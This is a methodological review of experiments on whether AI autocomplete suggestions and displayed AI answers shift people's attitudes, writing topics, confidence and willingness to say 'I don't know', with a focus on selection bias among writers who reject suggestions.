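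Comparing writers who reject every suggestion with the control group can hide a real effect. Suppose the control group averages 3.0 on testing, and the writers who reject everything are mostly sceptics who would have averaged 2.6 without an assistant. If the suggestions raise their average by 0.4 points, it reaches 3.0, and the comparison shows no effect.

The comparison can also show an effect where none exists. Fluent writers need less help from an assistant, and many of them probably did well in exams and may favor testing for that reason. If the people who reject every suggestion would have averaged 3.4 anyway, the comparison shows a shift of 0.4 points even though the suggestions didn't change their attitudes.

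Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this kind of bias can take any direction and any size. They imagine a civics class that makes pupils more interested in politics and more likely to vote. A researcher then looks only at pupils with little political interest. Among those who took the class, these are the pupils it failed to interest. Among those who didn't, they include many who would have responded to it. The pupils who didn't take the class may therefore vote more, which makes a useful class look harmful. Of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, 35 made this mistake by selecting on or adjusting for something the treatment might have changed.

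Statisticians have studied the same problem in trials where some people don't take the treatment they are offered. Nguyen, Stuart and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation*, express it as one equation with two unknowns. In the testing example, let *a* be the average answer that acceptors would have given without suggestions, and *n* the average that non-acceptors would have given. The control group reveals only the mixture:

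0.7*a* + 0.3*n* = 3.0

The values *n* = 2.6 and *a* = 3.17 satisfy the equation, and so do *n* = 3.4 and *a* = 2.83. More participants would make the 3.0 more precise, but only an assumption can separate *a* from *n*.

One common assumption is that an offer has no effect on people who turn it down. It can't be used to estimate *N* here because it assumes *N* is zero. Nguyen and colleagues also warn against it when people who decline still receive some of the active ingredients, as anyone who reads the grey text does. Another assumption is that people with the same measured background would have given the same answers on average without the treatment, whether or not they would have accepted it. No data can test this, so they recommend calculating how the estimate changes as the assumption becomes less true.

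Selection could fully explain the imagined shift of 0.45 among non-acceptors only if, without exposure, they would have been 0.45 points more favourable to testing than the average person. That would be surprising if opponents are the ones who reject suggestions, as the 2023 experiment indicates. Selection would then tend to make the estimate for non-acceptors too low, so a clearly measured shift of that size would be hard to explain by selection.

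### Does it help to ask people beforehand?

The second experiment recorded opinions weeks before the writing task, so each person's later opinions could be compared with their earlier ones. But asking beforehand may itself change how people respond to the treatment. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A gap of several weeks presumably reduces the risk.

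A baseline survey accounts for differences in people's initial attitudes, but not for changes of mind between that survey and the writing task. Suppose a woman has cooled on testing since the survey because her daughter had a miserable time with exams. She is now more likely to reject suggestions that praise testing, and the fall in her rating looks like a reaction against them. Another woman has come to favor testing after reading about it. She ignores the assistant because she has plenty of arguments of her own, and the rise in her rating looks like the assistant's influence.

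These drifts can be large without changing the control group's average. If would-be non-acceptors drift down by 0.35 points and everyone else drifts up by 0.15, the average change is 0.3 × (−0.35) + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0. The downward drift would then cancel a real exposure effect of 0.35 on the non-acceptors. With the signs reversed, non-acceptors would seem to have moved 0.35 points towards the AI even if they had never seen its suggestions.

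People's answers change between surveys even without persuasion. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an essay experiment with nearly 4,900 students in 39 laboratories. Most of the essays were about raising tuition fees, which almost all the students opposed. Students who wrote about something else still became 0.47 points more favourable to the increase, on a nine-point scale, between a survey about two weeks before the session and the end of the session. This may be because they started at 1.6 and had little room to move down.

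The same project gives a rough idea of how much selection can distort a result. Researchers in this field used to discard students who refused to argue for the unpopular policy. These students tend to hold the firmest views and be the hardest to persuade, so discarding them makes the essay look more persuasive. When Vaidis and colleagues discarded them, about a tenth of their participants, the effect rose modestly, from 0.26 to 0.31 standard deviations. Looking only at writers who accepted none of the suggested text means discarding about 70 percent of the people with an assistant, so the bias could be much larger.

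Experimenters could avoid the problem by randomly choosing which writers can accept suggestions, for instance by disabling the tab key for half of them.

### Could writing change the writer's mind?

The shift in the whole group also needs an explanation, and most of the possible explanations involve what people wrote rather than what they saw. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, and listed three possibilities. A fourth is self-persuasion in the narrow sense, where people convince themselves by thinking up reasons.

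| Explanation | What has to happen | Prediction for a writer who rejects everything and argues against testing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-persuasion | She produces reasons for testing herself | No shift towards testing |
| Cognitive dissonance | Her essay conflicts with her view, and she changes the view to end the discomfort | No shift towards testing |
| Self-perception | She infers her view from what she wrote | A shift away from testing, if anything |
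| Biased scanning | Arguments for testing come to mind more easily | Possibly a shift towards testing |

Cognitive dissonance and self-perception can shift a writer's attitude through text she accepts, because it appears in the essay under her name. Self-persuasion requires her to think of the reasons herself, which she doesn't do when she inserts a sentence with one key. All three can also work through sentences she types herself after a suggestion has steered her towards them. If the suggestions didn't affect her essay at all, only biased scanning can shift her attitude.

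Williams-Ceci also told Dolan that the shift "had something to do with" the more biased essays that people wrote. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't fit easily with the claim that seeing the suggestions is enough to shift attitudes. If the shift depends on the essay, writers who accepted none of the suggested text should shift only if the suggestions slanted the sentences they wrote themselves. A later analysis of the 2023 logs is relevant to whether this happened.

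The tuition experiment independently supports the idea that writing changes the writer's attitudes. Students who wrote in favour of higher fees became more favourable to them than students who wrote on other matters, by 0.26 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34). The effect size did not differ detectably between laboratories.

The reason attitudes shift is less certain. Dissonance theorists had long held that people must feel free to refuse, because otherwise they can blame the essay on their instructions and have no conflict to resolve. Vaidis and colleagues therefore reminded some students that writing was voluntary and told others to write. The reminder made students feel much freer but made no difference to their attitudes (*d* = −0.03). Students who argued for higher fees did feel more conflicted than those who wrote on other matters, but those who felt the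 most conflict ended up less favourable to higher fees. If discomfort drove the change, as the theory holds, they should have ended up more favourable. Vaidis and colleagues think the conflict counts against self-perception as an explanation, since self-perception involves no discomfort, but they could not rule out that students persuaded themselves.

This effect is close in size to the 0.22 and 0.19 found in the social media experiment, so influence through writing could explain those results even if exposure had no effect. But the students argued wholly for a position they opposed, while the assistants shifted what people wrote by only about half a standard deviation. For this smaller change in writing to change attitudes nearly as much, opinions about social media would have to be easier to move than students' opinions about their own fees, and they probably are.

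Jakesch and colleagues offer two further arguments about the mechanism, but neither settles it. The first is that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted a lot of its text. But those people also seem to have agreed with it more to begin with. The second is that posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by good arguments should build up gradually. But their measure of the posts included the accepted text, so the posts would lean that way from the first sentence if people accepted suggestions from the start, however their opinions were developing.

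### What does the static list show?

Attitudes shifted less in the group that read a list of arguments for testing than in the group with autocomplete. Neuroscience News reports the researchers' conclusion that easier recall of the arguments cannot fully explain the effect.

Comparing the list group with the control group is the closest these experiments come to testing exposure without acceptance. Participants were assigned to the list group at random and could not insert a suggestion with a key, so the comparison is free of selection on acceptance. The reports don't give the size of the list's effect, only that it was smaller than autocomplete's. An effect of 0.3 points would mean that exposure to arguments matters a good deal in this setting, while an effect of 0.02 would mean that it hardly matters.

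The list is still an imperfect model of passive exposure, because its readers went on to write an essay. Some of them probably used the arguments, so they too could have persuaded themselves. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), a study of 2,004 people, suggests that reading can also influence people who have no essay to write. But people read search summaries to learn something, which is usually not why they read grey text at the cursor.

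We also can't attribute the gap between the list and autocomplete to acceptance, because the two differed in other ways. People saw the list before writing, all at once and in the same form for everybody, whereas autocomplete appeared as they wrote, a couple of dozen words at a time, and continued whatever they had just typed. Autocomplete was also hard to ignore. Bhat and colleagues, who traced ideas through 1,291 sessions of writing with AI, found that reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central activity. A writer may remember an argument better if she sees it while working out what to say next than if she skimmed it on a list ten minutes earlier.

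This also weakens the case against biased scanning. The comparison with the list rules it out as a full explanation only if the list made the arguments as easy to recall as autocomplete did. If inline suggestions expose people to arguments more effectively, autocomplete could shift attitudes more than the list even if accepting suggestions made no difference.

### Why didn't the warnings work?

In the second experiment, some participants learned that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and others learned it right after. Neither message detectably reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had expected the early warning to help, as similar warnings do against misinformation.

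Warnings do seem to reduce persuasion by chatbots that argue openly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued for the views of academic economists. Without a warning, respondents' agreement with a misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after a brief message that the chatbot favoured the other party, and by 0.86 after a stronger one. The messages reduced the persuasive effect by 23 and 28 percent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning before a conversation gave some protection.

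We would expect this contrast if autocomplete changes attitudes through the writer's own essay. A person can discount what a chatbot tells her by trusting it less, but she has less reason to discount a paragraph she regards as her own. If that is the explanation, the failed warnings are evidence for self-persuasion and related mechanisms, not for an effect of mere exposure.

But the results may not differ as much as they appear to. If the 1,097 participants were spread evenly over four groups (no assistant, no warning, early warning and late warning), each had about 275 people. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. If the shift was again about half a point, and the standard deviation about one point, a warning would have had to halve the shift to be reliably detected. A reduction of a quarter, like the one in the chatbot experiment,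 would usually have been missed. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make such a reduction easier to detect, though probably not by enough. The warnings clearly didn't eliminate the effect, but they may have reduced it.

Some people may also have heard the warning about bias but decided that it didn't apply because the suggestions seemed sensible to them. Three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores.

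### Has anybody else found the effect?

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a close replication of any of the three experiments. One would be useful because many social priming findings failed to replicate when other teams tested them, although Williams-Ceci and colleagues did preregister their experiments.

The closest independent work is from the University of Michigan, where Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) built an assistant that helps people write a story about their own life under a future policy. One preregistered experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the assistant to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

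The assistant raised support for satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, a large effect. The difference for science funding was 0.10 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.24). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions on science funding were already more settled. News outlets had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite security, and political ideology explained more of people's answers. The effect was 0.21 among people who knew little about science funding and close to zero among the others. If the same holds for ordinary autocomplete, an experiment on abortion or gun control might find a much smaller effect than the ones on fracking and school tests did.

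These experiments aren't a replication of the autocomplete studies. Participants knew the general scenario in advance, and each started from a personalised opening that described the threat. The experiments tested these elements together with the suggestions, so they can't isolate the suggestions' effect.

In this study, how much AI text people accepted had no relation to their attitudes afterwards (coefficient −0.001, confidence interval −0.081 to 0.079). This doesn't establish that exposure shifts attitudes regardless of acceptance, because people chose how much to accept, so selection is a problem here as well. Those who accepted little may have been better at imagining the scenario on their own, which could have made up for the missing AI text. The result is also compatible with the personalised opening causing the entire shift in attitudes, with no effect from the suggestions.

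There are also null results for related outcomes. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether biased assistants pass their bias on to writers. It cites an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people kept writing stereotyped stories even though the assistant suggested words that contradicted the stereotype. This is weak evidence against an effect of whole sentences on attitudes, because the experiment measured the stories rather than the writers' attitudes, and single words carry no argument.

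In the Michigan logs, the assistant made 23,496 suggestions to 631 people, who accepted 4,068 of them. The average participant saw about 37 suggestions in six or seven minutes and turned down about 31. If unaccepted suggestions do change attitudes, most of the effect may occur in people who also accept a few, and a study limited to people who accept none would not measure it.

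## Do unaccepted suggestions change what people write in their own words?

If people who accept no suggestions change their attitudes through writing their own essays, the suggestions should affect the words they type themselves. The 2023 experiment about social media logged every change to the text, so researchers can check for this effect.

### Twenty topics in 1,291 essays

Bhat and colleagues searched those logs to complement their 19 interviews. They used 1,291 of the original 1,506 writing sessions, after removing damaged or incomplete records and people with unusual writing or pause times. Because they did not collect a new sample, agreement with the 2023 results is not a replication.

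To draw up a list of topics, the researchers had GPT-3.5 propose up to three for each sentence in 30 percent of the text. Software grouped the resulting several thousand topics into 40 clusters, which two researchers then merged and split into 20, such as privacy, misinformation, and loneliness. Anxiety and depression, for instance, became "mental health". GPT-4o then assigned topics to each burst of typing between two pauses and to the suggestion that appeared after it. One sentence could count towards several topics. General remarks such as "social media is good for society" had no topic and were excluded.

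People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it when text they accepted from the assistant was included, and 1.65 times the odds when only text they typed themselves was counted. If 20 percent of people would mention loneliness anyway, the first ratio would raise that to about 50 percent and the second to about 29 percent. Each further suggestion on a topic was also associated with 1.95 more self-written words about it.

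Judging by the logs, people also seem to have read much of what appeared at the cursor. Participants with an assistant had suggestions on their screens for about 110 seconds per essay. Bhat and colleagues calculated from the control group's pauses that suggestions would have been visible to its members for 72 seconds. They conclude that people spent at least 37 to 42 extra seconds evaluating suggestions. Some of that time may have gone to accepting text, which participants did one word at a time. Still, the suggestions evidently took up time, because people with an assistant finished only about 7.5 percent sooner even though an average of 31 percent of their text came from the AI. These are averages, though, and one interviewee reported typing fast to stop suggestions from appearing.

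### Did the topic or the suggestion come first?

The assistant builds each suggestion from what the writer has already typed, so the writer's topic can cause the suggestion. The odds ratio of 1.65 is therefore not clear evidence that suggestions lead people to think of topics.

Suppose a man has decided to write about loneliness before he sees any suggestion. He types "Many teenagers feel alone" and pauses. The language model continues his sentence with a suggestion that is also about loneliness. He ignores it and types the next sentence he had planned. The log now contains a suggestion and self-written text on the same topic, though the suggestion didn't affect what he wrote. Even the sentence he typed before the suggestion counts towards the match, because the analysis adds up each topic over the whole session.

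When what people type prompts the suggestions they see, the odds ratio can be large even if the suggestions have no influence. In a hypothetical group of 100 writers, 20 intend to write about loneliness and do so whatever they see. For 10 of them, their typing prompts a suggestion on the topic. Of the other 80, 24 see such a suggestion and ignore it. Among the 34 who see a suggestion, 10 write about loneliness and 24 don't. Among the 66 who see none, 10 do and 56 don't. The odds ratio is (10/24)/(10/56), or 2.3, which is higher than the 1.65 in the real data.

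Differences in topic popularity can also make suggestions appear to influence writing when they don't. The analysis pools all 20 topics without adjusting for how often people write about each one. Language models learn from what people write, so we should expect them to suggest popular topics more often. Suppose 40 percent of people write about friends and family and 60 percent see a suggestion about it, while 10 percent write about privacy and 20 percent see a suggestion about it. Suppose also that seeing a suggestion makes no difference within either topic. Pooling the two topics would still make the odds of writing about a topic 1.9 times as high for people who saw a suggestion on it.

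Essay length may also explain part of the 1.95-word figure, because people who write longer essays tend to pause more often, see more suggestions and type more words on each topic.

Self-written text may also elaborate on accepted text. One interviewee accepted a sentence saying that social media connects people all over the world, then typed an account of their own experience to explain why. The analysis correctly counts that account as self-written, but it followed from accepting a suggestion. So even if suggestions caused the whole association, the odds ratio for self-written text would not measure the effect of exposure alone.

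The confidence interval around the 1.65 (1.50 to 1.82) accounts only for chance, so its narrowness does not address these objections. It is probably too narrow even as a measure of chance, because the formula treats one writer's 20 topics as if they came from 20 different people. Bhat and colleagues describe their own work as "not strictly causal".

### Comparing the two assistants

The 2023 experiment avoids much of this problem by randomly assigning participants to an assistant that praised social media or one that criticised it. Roughly equal shares of both groups must have planned to write about loneliness. If one group wrote about it more, neither the writers' plans nor the topic's general popularity can explain the difference.

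The topics did differ in the expected direction. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in that group's essays. Participants had typed about half of that, 7.5 percent, themselves.

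This is good evidence that an assistant's slant changes what essays are about. The evidence for self-written text is weaker than it could be. Bhat and colleagues fitted a line through 40 points, one for each combination of topic and assistant. For every extra percentage point of suggestions on a topic, its share of the whole text rose by 0.64 points and its share of self-written text by 0.24. But the topics suggested more often also tended to be more popular, so popularity contributes to the slope. Subtracting one group's share of each topic from the other's would remove that contribution.

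The control group is a less reliable comparison. GPT-4o labelled sentences from that group's finished essays, not bursts of typing. The cleaning also removed about 9 percent of the control group but 17 percent of each of the two assistant groups, based on the group sizes from 2023. Suggestions affect how long people pause, and pause time was one of the grounds for exclusion, so the people left in the control group may differ from those left in the other two.

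Comparing only self-written text between the assistants still leaves some bias, because the assistants changed what people accepted as well as what they saw. This is the same problem of selection on acceptance, except that it affects which words are compared instead of which people. Suppose 20 out of 100 people in each group plan to write about addiction. With the critical assistant, 8 of them accept a sentence that makes their point and type nothing more about it. Only 12 people in that group then type anything about addiction, compared with 20 in the other group, so the suggestions seem to have discouraged people from writing about it. Elaboration can create the opposite bias. If 15 people accept a sentence about addiction that they would never have written and add an example of their own, self-written text on the topic increases, but not just because they saw the suggestion. The difference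 between the randomly assigned groups combines these effects with any effect of merely seeing the suggestions.

So an independent team that repeated the experiment would very probably find the slant in the essays as a whole, and probably some of it in the self-written text too. It is unknown how much of the slant in the self-written text would remain if nobody could accept suggestions.

### What rejected suggestions did

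The interviews are more direct on this point, since participants commented on particular suggestions they had turned down.

Some participants got ideas from suggestions they rejected. One turned a suggestion down but kept thinking about it, "wanting to put my spin on" it. Another was much less positive about social media than the assistant was, and said a suggestion was "making me want to argue against this". This participant decided to replace the suggested text with something "much more negative".

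Both reactions increase the number of people writing about a topic, but they shift the opinions expressed in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people reject a suggestion that social media relieves loneliness. The suggestion reminds 15 of them of a friend whom social media helped, and they write about that. Another 10 write about loneliness to dispute the claim. Then 25 more people write about loneliness, but the balance of opinion in the essays moves towards the AI's position by only 5. If the numbers were reversed, 25 more people would still write about loneliness, but the essays would move away from the AI's position. A strong effect on topics is therefore compatible with an effect on attitudes in either direction, or none. Arguing against a suggestion could even strengthen someone's original view through self-persuasion, because she has just thought of new reasons for it.

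One participant denied any influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". That is a good reason only if rejected suggestions have no effect.

The interviews could also have overstated the influence. The interview guide included a question about where the idea for a sentence came from, with the suggestion as one possible source, and an invitation to compare their writing with the previous suggestion. A cooperative participant looking at two similar sentences may well agree that one inspired the other. The interviews show that idea seeding and counterargument are plausible, but not how common either is.

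### Experiments that changed the suggestions

If researchers decide who sees suggestions, or which way the suggestions lean, what writers already planned to say can't explain the difference between conditions. Several experiments have done this, but most of them analyze accepted suggestions together with the text people wrote themselves.

In an early study, *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each on a phone keyboard that showed three suggested words always, never, or only when the system was confident. They called a word predictable if the system would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. This definition applies even when suggestions are switched off, so they could compare all the captions on the same measure.

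Captions contained on average 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.6 with constant suggestions, a difference of 1.1 (confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). The number of predictable words rose by only about 0.4, which could be due to chance, so people apparently left some unpredictable words out rather than replacing them all with predictable ones. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a person about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested and skips "green". In 69 percent of the captions written without suggestions, they found at least one place where this could have happened, but they thought of the explanation only after seeing the data.

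The writer may have skipped "green" by tapping "tennis", so a missing word could result from accepting a suggestion, even though nobody can accept an omission itself. The measure doesn't distinguish tapped words from typed ones, and every participant accepted at least one suggestion. The study therefore shows that a keyboard with suggestions changes captions, but it doesn't separate the effect of seeing suggestions from the effect of using them.

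In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) varied the slant instead. In their preregistered experiment, 414 people continued seven short stories on their phones. For 340 of them, the keyboard suggested single words, with the direction of the slant chosen at random for each story. For example, if a story opened with a new president's first 100 days, the suggestions would make the president either a man or a woman. The table gives the number of male characters participants wrote for every female one.

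| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Suggestions of a woman clearly changed the proportion of people who wrote about a woman, but the experiment can be mistaken for a null result because men remained in the majority throughout. Suggestions of a man made no significant difference compared with no suggestions, presumably because most people were going to write about a man anyway.

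These totals combine accepted and typed words. More than a quarter of the people given suggestions wrote at least one story in which they had accepted over 90 percent of the words. Baumler and Daumé note that merely observing suggestions might influence a story. Their totals would include such an effect but can't isolate it.

Their word-by-word analysis does separate accepted words from typed ones, and one result nearly addresses this question. When the keyboard suggested a female partner for the detective, some people overrode it with their own words. Of these overrides, 27 percent still led to a female partner when the story had introduced the partner as trustworthy, and 13 percent did when the partner was untrustworthy. These results may show only what people would have written unaided, rather than an effect of the rejected suggestion, because about 12 percent of partners were women even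 without suggestions, and women were more common among the trustworthy partners. People also choose whether to override a suggestion, so even a clear gap would be hard to interpret.

Suggestions that presidents should be threatening had almost no effect on whether people wrote about threatening presidents. Only 8 of the 162 stories written with these suggestions contained one, about the same share as in the other stories. When the keyboard suggested a threatening woman, people wrote about more female presidents than they did without suggestions, but made them benevolent. A single score for how closely a text follows the AI would not show that people took up the suggested gender but not the threat.

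The 47-person experiment in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* avoided the problem of suggestions that depend on the writer's text. Participants read a short story by O. Henry about two old friends, one of whom turns out to be a wanted man. They then wrote an analysis of the wanted man's decision to keep an appointment made twenty years before, and retold the ending from the other friend's point of view. Each person had an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks, which the researchers had prepared in advance and which was the same for everyone who saw it. The researchers compared all the responses with the suggestion for that task, including those by people who hadn't seen it. The responses written without AI show how many words people share with the suggestion just because they are writing about the same story.

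In the analysis task, the suggestion was a complete answer, and seeing it raised the share of distinct words that a response had in common with it from 10.4 to 12.8 percent (*d* = 0.90). In the retelling task, the suggestion was a five-point outline, and the share rose only from 8.2 to 8.7 percent. Yet more people said they had used the outline (22) than the complete answer (15). An outline contains few words to copy, and a writer can follow its order of events in different language. Word overlap is therefore a poor measure of borrowed ideas, which are what people are most likely to take from a suggestion they reject. The tasks also differed in other ways, so we can't say which difference mattered.

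This experiment didn't separate accepted text from what people wrote themselves either, and 37 of the 47 people said they had used the suggestion. The other 10 come closest to a group that didn't accept it, but they are too few to analyse and were self-selected.

One study that separated writers' own text from the model's found no sign of influence on what people typed. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 writers produce 300 essays, some alone, some with GPT-3 and some with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. A log recorded whether each character came from the writer or the model. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than essays written alone, but the extra similarity came from the model's text. In the writers' own text, common five-word phrases were about as frequent as in essays written without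 AI. The main points that writers contributed were also no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3.

This counts against the idea that suggestions make everyone's own sentences more alike, but it is weaker evidence on whether writers pick up ideas from suggestions they reject. The researchers set the models to produce varied text, so two people writing on the same question could see quite different suggestions, and taking ideas from them would not necessarily make their essays more similar. Comparing five-word phrases would also miss an idea that a writer had put into her own words. The researchers compared the writers' points only between the two models, so an influence that both models shared would not show up.

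The writers also pressed a key to request each set of suggestions, and they accepted a suggestion about 70 percent of the time. A writer who asks for help when stuck may use it and then return to her own plan. A slanted assistant that shows suggestions at every pause gives her many more chances to react to sentences she doesn't want.

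## Do answers displayed unasked change confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"?

Unlike essay writers, who have to write something, people facing a factual question can decline to answer, and an AI answer on the screen might change that decision. Suppose a survey asks the woman from the testing experiment what percentage of colleges require test scores, and she has no idea. She might leave the box blank, but if "60 percent" is already displayed beside it, she may feel able to answer.

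### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the pet that Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always invent an answer. They wanted an unreliable AI because a drop in "I don't know" with a reliable one could simply mean that people were sensibly using good information. Blanks, random typing and "I don't know" all counted as withheld answers, while a tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

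In the first four experiments, participants who could request the AI's answer withheld 1 to 8 percent of their own answers, depending on the experiment and condition, while those without AI withheld 17 to 44 percent.

In Study 4, the 853 participants could not choose whether to see AI answers. For about half of them, one of three stored AI answers appeared automatically with each question. About half also had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer, and they saw a reminder of this rule with every question. The table gives the percentage of questions with each outcome (the last column is 100% minus the other two).

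| | Withheld | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes, no advice | 35 | 27 | 38 |
| No stakes, advice displayed | 1 | 7 | 92 |
| Stakes, no advice | 39 | 27 | 34 |
| Stakes, advice displayed | 7 | 14 | 79 |

Displaying an answer reduced the number of questions people left unanswered by about a third of all questions, with or without stakes. Under the payment rule, these averages imply a loss of about 4 cents per person over the six questions without advice and about 39 cents with it, while leaving all six blank would have cost nothing.

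Each drop in withholding is roughly one standard deviation. If the effect shrank as much as findings typically do when others repeat them, about 0.4 standard deviations would remain, which is still easy to detect. The result appeared in all five experiments, four of them preregistered. But the same team ran all five using the same six questions, so we know more about whether the effect recurs with these questions than about how well it generalises. It might be much smaller when people know more about the subject or have caught the AI in a mistake before.

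### The prediction about stakes

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that money would make people withhold more answers, with a smaller increase when AI advice was available. The prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In Study 4, money raised withholding by 4.8 percentage points without advice and by 6.0 points with it.

The data can't establish the paper's conclusion that stakes and advice act largely independently. The difference between the increases in withheld answers with and without advice has a confidence interval of roughly −7 to +10 points, which easily includes the −4.8 expected if advice had completely cancelled the effect of stakes. The conclusion also depends on measuring the change in points rather than as a ratio. Stakes made withheld answers about six times as common when advice was displayed (1.2 to 7.1 percent) but only 1.1 times as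 common when it wasn't. On the ratio scale, the two factors clearly interact, in the opposite direction from the prediction. The experiment does show that a small payment leaves most of the effect of displayed advice intact.

### Who rejected the advice?

This is strong evidence that displaying an answer changes whether people answer at all, because the researchers chose at random who would see one. It isn't yet evidence about unaccepted advice, because someone who would have left the box blank but types "monkey" because the AI did has accepted the advice. Many participants evidently did this. Without stakes, the display reduced correct answers from 27 to 7 percent, so people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

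Marcoccia and colleagues did not report how often people gave the AI's answer, or separately analyse those who gave a different one. They interpret the extra correct answers under stakes as people overriding the advice, but people could also get some answers right by copying the AI. Two of the 18 stored AI answers overlap with answers that the researchers accepted, a green turtle in one film and white uniforms (with blue trim) in another. A person who copied everything would therefore get between 6 and 11 percent right on average, depending on how the researchers scored the uniforms. Without stakes, people got 7 percent right, which is compatible with almost universal copying. The 14 percent under stakes is more than copying should produce, so some people probably relied on their own memory or looked the answer up.

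The data could be used to measure copying, because each person saw one of three stored AI answers, chosen at random. Suppose 70 percent of people answer "monkey" when the AI's answer is a monkey, and 2 percent do when it is a falcon or a dove. Then about 68 percent of the people shown "monkey" gave that answer because they had seen it.

It is harder to tell how the display affected people who didn't give the AI's answer. Comparing how often they said "I don't know" with how often the control group did would be misleading, because people who know the answer are more likely to reject a wrong suggestion and would rarely have said "I don't know" even without the display.

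Selection on acceptance can again bias the comparison between people who reject advice and a control group. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 35 would withhold an answer if they saw no advice. When the AI's answer appears, 34 of those 35 copy it and one still withholds. Of the other 65, 50 copy it and 15 give their own answer. Only one of the 16 people who didn't take the advice withheld, or 6 percent, compared with 35 percent in the control group. Rejected advice therefore appears to make people far less willing to say "I don't know", even though all 16 did what they would have done without it. The bias would run the other way if cautious people, who withhold a lot anyway, were the ones who distrust the AI.

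The display could still have a real effect on people who reject the advice. Someone might read that Asenath has a pet falcon, feel sure that the animal had fur, and correctly guess "cat" when she would otherwise have written nothing. The display would have changed her decision to answer even though she rejected its content.

### Confidence in whose answer?

The confidence results come from Study 2, in which 812 people could request advice and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Study 4 did not collect confidence ratings.

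| | Average confidence | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes, no AI | 29.6 | 28 |
| No stakes, AI available | 75.9 | 10 |
| Stakes, no AI | 37.7 | 33 |
| Stakes, AI available | 73.5 | 17 |

People with AI were far too confident, while people without it were about as confident as they should have been, if we read the scale as a percentage chance of being right.

The difference in how many answers people withheld can't explain much of the gap. People without AI withheld more answers and presumably gave those low ratings, but even if they rated every withheld answer at zero, their average for the answers they did give would be only about 36.

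It is less clear what people were confident in. When there were no stakes, people who could request the AI's answer did so for an average of 5.4 of the six questions, so most ratings probably describe an answer that the AI supplied. A woman who mistakenly trusts the AI can be fairly sure that the pirate ship in *Asterix* has a boar on its bow while knowing that she doesn't remember the ship. Her rating would then reflect her trust in the AI rather than greater confidence in her own memory.

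Asking about confidence may also have changed people's behaviour. When there was no AI and no stakes, participants withheld 17 percent of answers in Study 2 and between 32 and 44 percent in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question encouraged guessing and dropped it from the later studies.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people separately about their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In a preregistered experiment with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who would receive AI advice, which participants were free to ignore. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI.

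But people whose plans resembled the advice more closely also reported more confidence, so the gain may come from using the advice rather than from seeing it. In a companion experiment, 200 people could choose whether to request advice, and those who declined became more confident in themselves. Rejecting the advice itself can't explain this, because they declined before any appeared. They may just have found planning a dinner party easier than they expected.

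### Keeping an answer but losing confidence

A person who keeps an answer after an AI disagrees with it may still have become less sure of it.

Suppose a man chooses between three diagnoses. He thinks the first is 80 percent likely and the others 10 percent each. An AI that is right 70 percent of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong diagnosis, names the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of his own choice falls to

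(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15) = 0.12/0.205 ≈ 0.59

He should keep the first diagnosis because it is still the most likely, but he should be 59 percent sure of it instead of 80. A record of his answers would show no influence.

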